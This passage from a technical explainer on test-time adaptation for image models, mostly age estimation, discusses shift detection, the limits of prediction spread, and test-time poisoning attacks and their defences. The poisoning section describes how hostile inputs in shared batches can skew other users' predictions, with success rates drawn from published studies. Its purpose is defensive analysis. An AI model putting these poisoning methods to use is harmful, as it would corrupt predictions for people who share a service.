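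The same stake, $\varepsilon$, also determines the update. The method replaces the percentile $u$ of the image's entropy with $\tfrac12\varepsilon u^2+(1-\tfrac12\varepsilon)u$, then adjusts the normalisation layers' affine parameters to move the entropy to the new percentile. With a stake of 1, a percentile of 0.9 becomes 0.855. A stake of 0 leaves the percentile unchanged, so the model stays close to its source parameters when the data haven't shifted.

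On severely corrupted ImageNet-C images, processed one at a time, this raised the accuracy of a transformer with LN from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for EATA. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 with GN rose from 31.4% to 38.9%, almost the same as with EATA (38.6%).

The test can miss a change that leaves the average percentile at 0.5, for example when some images become much easier and others much harder. It can also react to harmless changes, and Bar and colleagues warn that label shift may trigger unnecessary adaptation. Because the updates push the entropies back towards their source distribution, the money stops growing once the distributions match, whether or not accuracy has recovered.

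Bar and colleagues suggest that the matching could work with other label-free losses. For age estimation, a developer could bet on the percentile of each photograph's distance from the source features. The test would detect a shift in the features, but it would respond the same way to a new camera as to an older population.

### What spread can and cannot reveal

Ordinary regression models have no entropy to monitor, so the natural warning signal is the spread of their predictions over altered copies of an input, or over several runs with dropout. For predictions $\hat y_i$ with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$,

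$$\text{average of }(\hat y_i-y)^2=(m-y)^2+s^2 .$$

As long as the alterations leave the correct answer unchanged, the variance of the predictions across the copies is a lower limit on their mean squared error. A large variance therefore shows that some of the predictions are wrong, but they can also be wrong when the variance is small, because it doesn't include the bias $m-y$, the difference between the mean prediction and the correct answer. If the model predicts 75, 76 and 77 for three copies of a photograph of a 45-year-old, the standard deviation is under one year and the error is about 31 years.

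Camera faults often produce this kind of shared error, because every copy starts from the same noisy photograph. The spread is also useless as a signal for methods that minimise it, such as the forecasting method of Wu and colleagues. The digit network that collapsed under variance minimisation would have looked excellent by this measure.

Monitoring the average prediction as well would catch some of these failures, although a real change in the population also moves the average.

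### The missing evidence for regression

The calibration studies of Tent, EATA and their successors all concern classification or segmentation. The main tests of affine-only updates in regression, by Adachi and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues, measure prediction error. There seem to be no published measurements of how often prediction intervals contain the truth after such updates, with either BN or LN. It is therefore unknown whether feature alignment makes intervals too narrow, in the way that entropy minimisation makes classifiers overconfident. The alignment loss penalises features that vary too little, which should prevent the most obvious form of overconfidence, but it does nothing to keep the stored errors valid.

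A developer could measure coverage directly with a few labels, for example by taking 50 randomly chosen target photographs with known ages and rejecting the intervals if 40 or fewer contain the true age. Intervals with 90% true coverage would fail this check about 2% of the time, and intervals with 70% coverage, like those of the adapted model in the camera example, would fail it about 96% of the time. The result holds only for the parameters and conditions at the time of the check, so the developer would have to repeat it if the model keeps adapting.

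## Can an attacker steer the model through its test batches?

Test-time adaptation uses a model's inputs as training data, so anyone who can send photographs to a shared age-estimation service, or put something in front of its camera, can change the ages it predicts for other people. This is called *test-time poisoning*, and it requires no access to the original training data. With a frozen model, a misleading photograph can affect only its own prediction. Poisoning can do more harm than accidental drift because an attacker can choose inputs that all push the model in the same direction.

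### Two routes to other people's predictions

In a BN network that refreshes its statistics, hostile inputs immediately distort the normalisation of their own batch, but not of later batches. Suppose a feature normally has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and three inputs in a batch of 64 give it the value 10. The batch mean rises to 0.47 and the standard deviation to 2.33. The layer then normalises a value of 2 from a legitimate input to (2 − 0.47)/2.33 = 0.66.

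An attacker can also influence the model through the proxy loss. The loss depends on the whole batch, so malicious inputs change its gradient, and the updated scales and shifts then apply to everyone's inputs. Layer normalisation (LN) prevents attacks through shared batch statistics, but not attacks through the loss. The change also persists in later batches until further updates or a reset undo it.

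### Attacks on classifiers

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who knows the model's current parameters and can read the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. The researchers used six methods to adapt BN classifiers to moderately corrupted images in batches of 200. In each batch, the attacker tried to make the network put one image that the attacker had not altered into a chosen wrong category. On ImageNet-C, ten malicious images (5% of the batch) succeeded in at least 92.8% of batches with every method. On CIFAR-10-C, the attacker needed to control 20% of the batch to succeed 83% to 93% of the time.

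An attacker could also try to raise the error on benign images in general. When 10% of each ImageNet-C batch was malicious, the error on the benign images rose from 47.8% to 79.0% if the network only recomputed its BN statistics, and from 45.5% to 75.0% if it used Tent. These attacks were designed to exploit only the shared statistics, so the results give little evidence about attacks that work through the parameter updates.

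Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that assuming an attacker can see other users' images or the live parameters exaggerates the danger, because a customer of a cloud service normally can't. They also object to the assumption in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) that the attacker can submit all the hostile inputs before any honest ones arrive. Their own attacker knows the original model, which is often public, but sees only the answers to the inputs it submits.

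The paper describes hostile batches as arriving between honest ones, so most of the damage must come through the parameters. However, another passage describes mixing both kinds of input in one batch, so the separation may not be complete. Half of all inputs were hostile. The table gives the error rate, in per cent, of BN classifiers on honest images at the highest corruption severity. "Attacked" is the worst result among the seven attacks tried on CIFAR-10-C and the five tried on ImageNet-C.

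| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attacked | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 43.8 | 43.8 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Tent | 19.7 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 78.0 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 45.2 | – | – |
| TTAC (feature alignment) | 17.4 | 34.0 | – | – |
| SAR | 18.9 | 26.8 | 61.3 | 72.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 18.3 | 63.0 | 68.8 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 19.1 | 53.4 | 59.9 |

On ImageNet-C, every method still beat the frozen model when half the stream was hostile. This is partly because the frozen model was wrong on 82% of the images, so an attacker had to undo a large improvement before adaptation did worse than the frozen model. On a mild shift, where adaptation gains a few points at most, a much weaker attack would be enough.

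Smaller shares of hostile inputs did less damage, but they still raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C from about 20% to 39% when a tenth of the inputs were hostile and to 62% when a fifth were. SAR's error rose by only one point in the first case and two in the second.

Keeping the live parameters secret gave almost no protection. Su and colleagues let the attacker build a local imitation of the adapted model from the model's answers. That attacker raised Tent's error to 73.9%, compared with 73.6% for one who could read the parameters directly.

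*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studies an attack that is harder to notice than a general rise in errors. The network gives the attacker's chosen category only to images carrying a particular mark, such as a small patch, and treats other images much as it would without an attack. The attacker knows the original model but not the adaptation method. When half the images in each batch of 200 were hostile, 67% to 97% of the marked images got the attacker's category, depending on the dataset, the mark and the adaptation method. The overall distribution of predicted categories hardly changed.

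This attack works mainly through the shared BN statistics and requires the attacker to control a large share of the batch. Its success rate averaged about 60% when the attacker's share varied between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when the share was near 10% in most batches.

### What this implies for LN and regression

None of these studies reports an attack on a regression model, and the three with detailed results used convolutional classifiers with BN. The rest of this part is therefore inference from the formulas.

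The closest evidence comes from attacks that raised the error of TTAC, the feature-alignment method from Su, Xu and Jia's 2022 paper, from 17.4% to 34.0%. TTAC updates the whole feature extractor of a BN network, so an LN model that changes only its scales and shifts might be less vulnerable. But Su and colleagues designed their attacks around class probabilities, and an attack aimed at the alignment loss could be stronger.

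An alignment loss tends to have the same effect as refreshed BN statistics, but gradually. With the three hostile inputs above, one direction adds about 1.9 to SSA's unweighted loss, compared with 0.03 for an ordinary batch of 64. Gradient steps can lower this by shifting and shrinking the feature until the whole batch, including the hostile inputs, has the stored mean and variance. If the attack continued until the match was complete, a value of 2 from an honest input would again become 0.66. If predicted age follows that feature, with a source mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 20, the model would estimate a 75-year-old's age as 48.

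The attacker may not need doctored images. Suppose a tenth of every batch consists of genuine photographs of 100-year-olds. The average prediction rises by 6.5 years, and an alignment loss pushes everyone's estimate down by up to that amount. A filter for strange images would not flag these photographs.

A small shift in features also affects more inputs in a regression model than in a classifier. It changes a classifier's answer only for images near a boundary between categories, but it moves every regression prediction a little.

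One advantage of LN is that if the model predicts before it updates, a hostile batch cannot affect the predictions for that batch, and the operator has time to inspect the update before using it.

How long the damage lasts would depend on the parameters affected. In the one-parameter illustration of drift, the displacement halves about every seven batches of ordinary data. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* reports that its classifiers always recovered after the attack, but that the drop in performance could have caused a safety incident before they did. Parameter changes in directions that barely affect the alignment loss could last much longer.

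### Defences and their costs

Wu and colleagues defended against this attack by blending the batch's BN statistics with the stored source statistics, giving the source 60% of the weight, and using only source statistics in the last few layers. On ImageNet-C with 10% of the batch malicious, this roughly halved the attack's success rate with little loss of accuracy. Using only source statistics in every layer would completely prevent attacks through the batch statistics, but in their tests it also removed the benefit of adaptation.

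*MedBN* (2024) makes the BN statistics harder to move by basing them on medians. In the example with three hostile inputs out of 64, the median moves by only about 0.06 standard deviations, while the mean moves by 0.47. The method can be added to most TTA methods that adapt BN layers, and it greatly improved robustness in the paper's tests. But Nguyen and Nguyen's attack still succeeded on 72% to 84% of marked images with MedBN, compared with 79% to 96% without it. Half the inputs in those tests were hostile, and at that share a median no longer offers any guarantee.

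An LN model has no batch statistics to protect, but a developer could apply the same median-based approach to the mean and variance in an alignment loss. For Gaussian features, a median's standard error is about 25% larger than a mean's, so the median of a batch of 64 would be only about as precise as the mean of 41 examples. The median would also suit SSA's projected features better than raw ones, since a raw feature that is usually zero has a median of zero.

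Training the source model on deliberately perturbed images (adversarial training) made attacks less effective in both 2023 studies. Wu and colleagues found that it cut the success rate by about 80% when 4% of an ImageNet-C batch was malicious, but attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time when 16% was malicious. Adversarial training also takes more computation, lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and isn't an option for someone who receives a finished model.

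Su and colleagues started from plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C and added safeguards one at a time, including filters and slower updates. The table shows the error on benign images under two attacks, one using malicious images that the model classifies confidently and the other using malicious images it is uncertain about.

| Safeguards | Confident hostile images | Uncertain hostile images |
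|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Skip uncertain images | 46.2 | 35.9 |
| Also require agreement between altered copies | 24.0 | 20.1 |
| Also use a moving-average teacher | 20.2 | 19.8 |

With all three, the error was about the same as Tent's without an attack. The altered copies take extra computation, and the teacher slows learning. The protection may weaken once an attacker expects it. Nguyen and Nguyen found that CoTTA, which uses altered copies and a teacher, cut their attack's success rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the hostile images raised it to 41%. Skipping uncertain images didn't stop the attack either, because the model was more confident on the hostile images than on the ordinary ones.

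A regression model has no entropy to filter on, so a developer could instead skip inputs whose features lie far from the source data. That would also discard many of the inputs from a new camera, and adaptation is meant to learn from those inputs.

A smaller learning rate protects against a short attack but only delays a sustained one. Anchoring the parameters to their source values limits how far they can finally move, but it equally limits the correction for a real camera fault. After a reset, an attacker who keeps sending inputs can start again.

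*Separate copies for separate users.* The operator can adapt a separate model for each customer, so that hostile inputs harm only the customer who sent them. This takes unusually little memory when adaptation changes only LN parameters. For ViT-B/16, the copies for 10,000 customers would take up 1.5 gigabytes, and all of them could share the remaining weights. However, each customer must supply enough photographs to adapt on, and SSA did poorly on the digit task with batches of eight. Separate copies also don't protect a customer whose inputs can come from outsiders, such as a shop with a camera that anyone can walk past.

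Adapting to a single input and then resetting is the extreme form of separation. Wu and colleagues point out that this avoids the risk altogether but usually gives lower accuracy than adapting on batches.

Limiting how far the adapted model's predictions can differ from those of a frozen copy also limits the damage from poisoning, because test batches cannot change the frozen copy. With a limit of five years, poisoning can add at most five years to the frozen model's error. The limit applies to each photograph, so it would hold even against an attack on marked photographs only, which an average over the whole stream could miss. But it blocks large corrections too, so it suits mild shifts, where the frozen model is nearly right and adaptation can improve it only a little.

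### Skewed data without an attacker

The photographs of 100-year-olds would have the same effect if they came from a nearby retirement home instead of an attacker. Adachi and colleagues warn about biased target data because of this danger.

Adaptation can harm one group while reducing the average error. Suppose a new camera adds ten years to the predicted ages of lighter-skinned people, who make up 90% of the photographs, and doesn't affect the predictions for darker-skinned people. The average prediction rises by nine years. Recentring subtracts nine years from everyone, which leaves the majority one year too high and the minority, whose predictions were correct, nine years too low. The average error falls from 9 years to 1.8, so the adaptation looks like a success.

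Real updates to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ could do better than this, because they act on many features, some of which may differ between the groups. But a loss that compares only whole-batch statistics does not penalise errors on a small group.

Giving both groups equal weight in the updates would subtract five years from everyone and leave both groups off by five years. The errors would be more even, but the average error would be 5 years instead of 1.8. Correcting each group separately would remove both errors if the system knows which group each person belongs to. Many operators won't have that information, or may not be allowed to collect it. A small labelled sample from each group would at least show which group's predictions get worse when the average improves.
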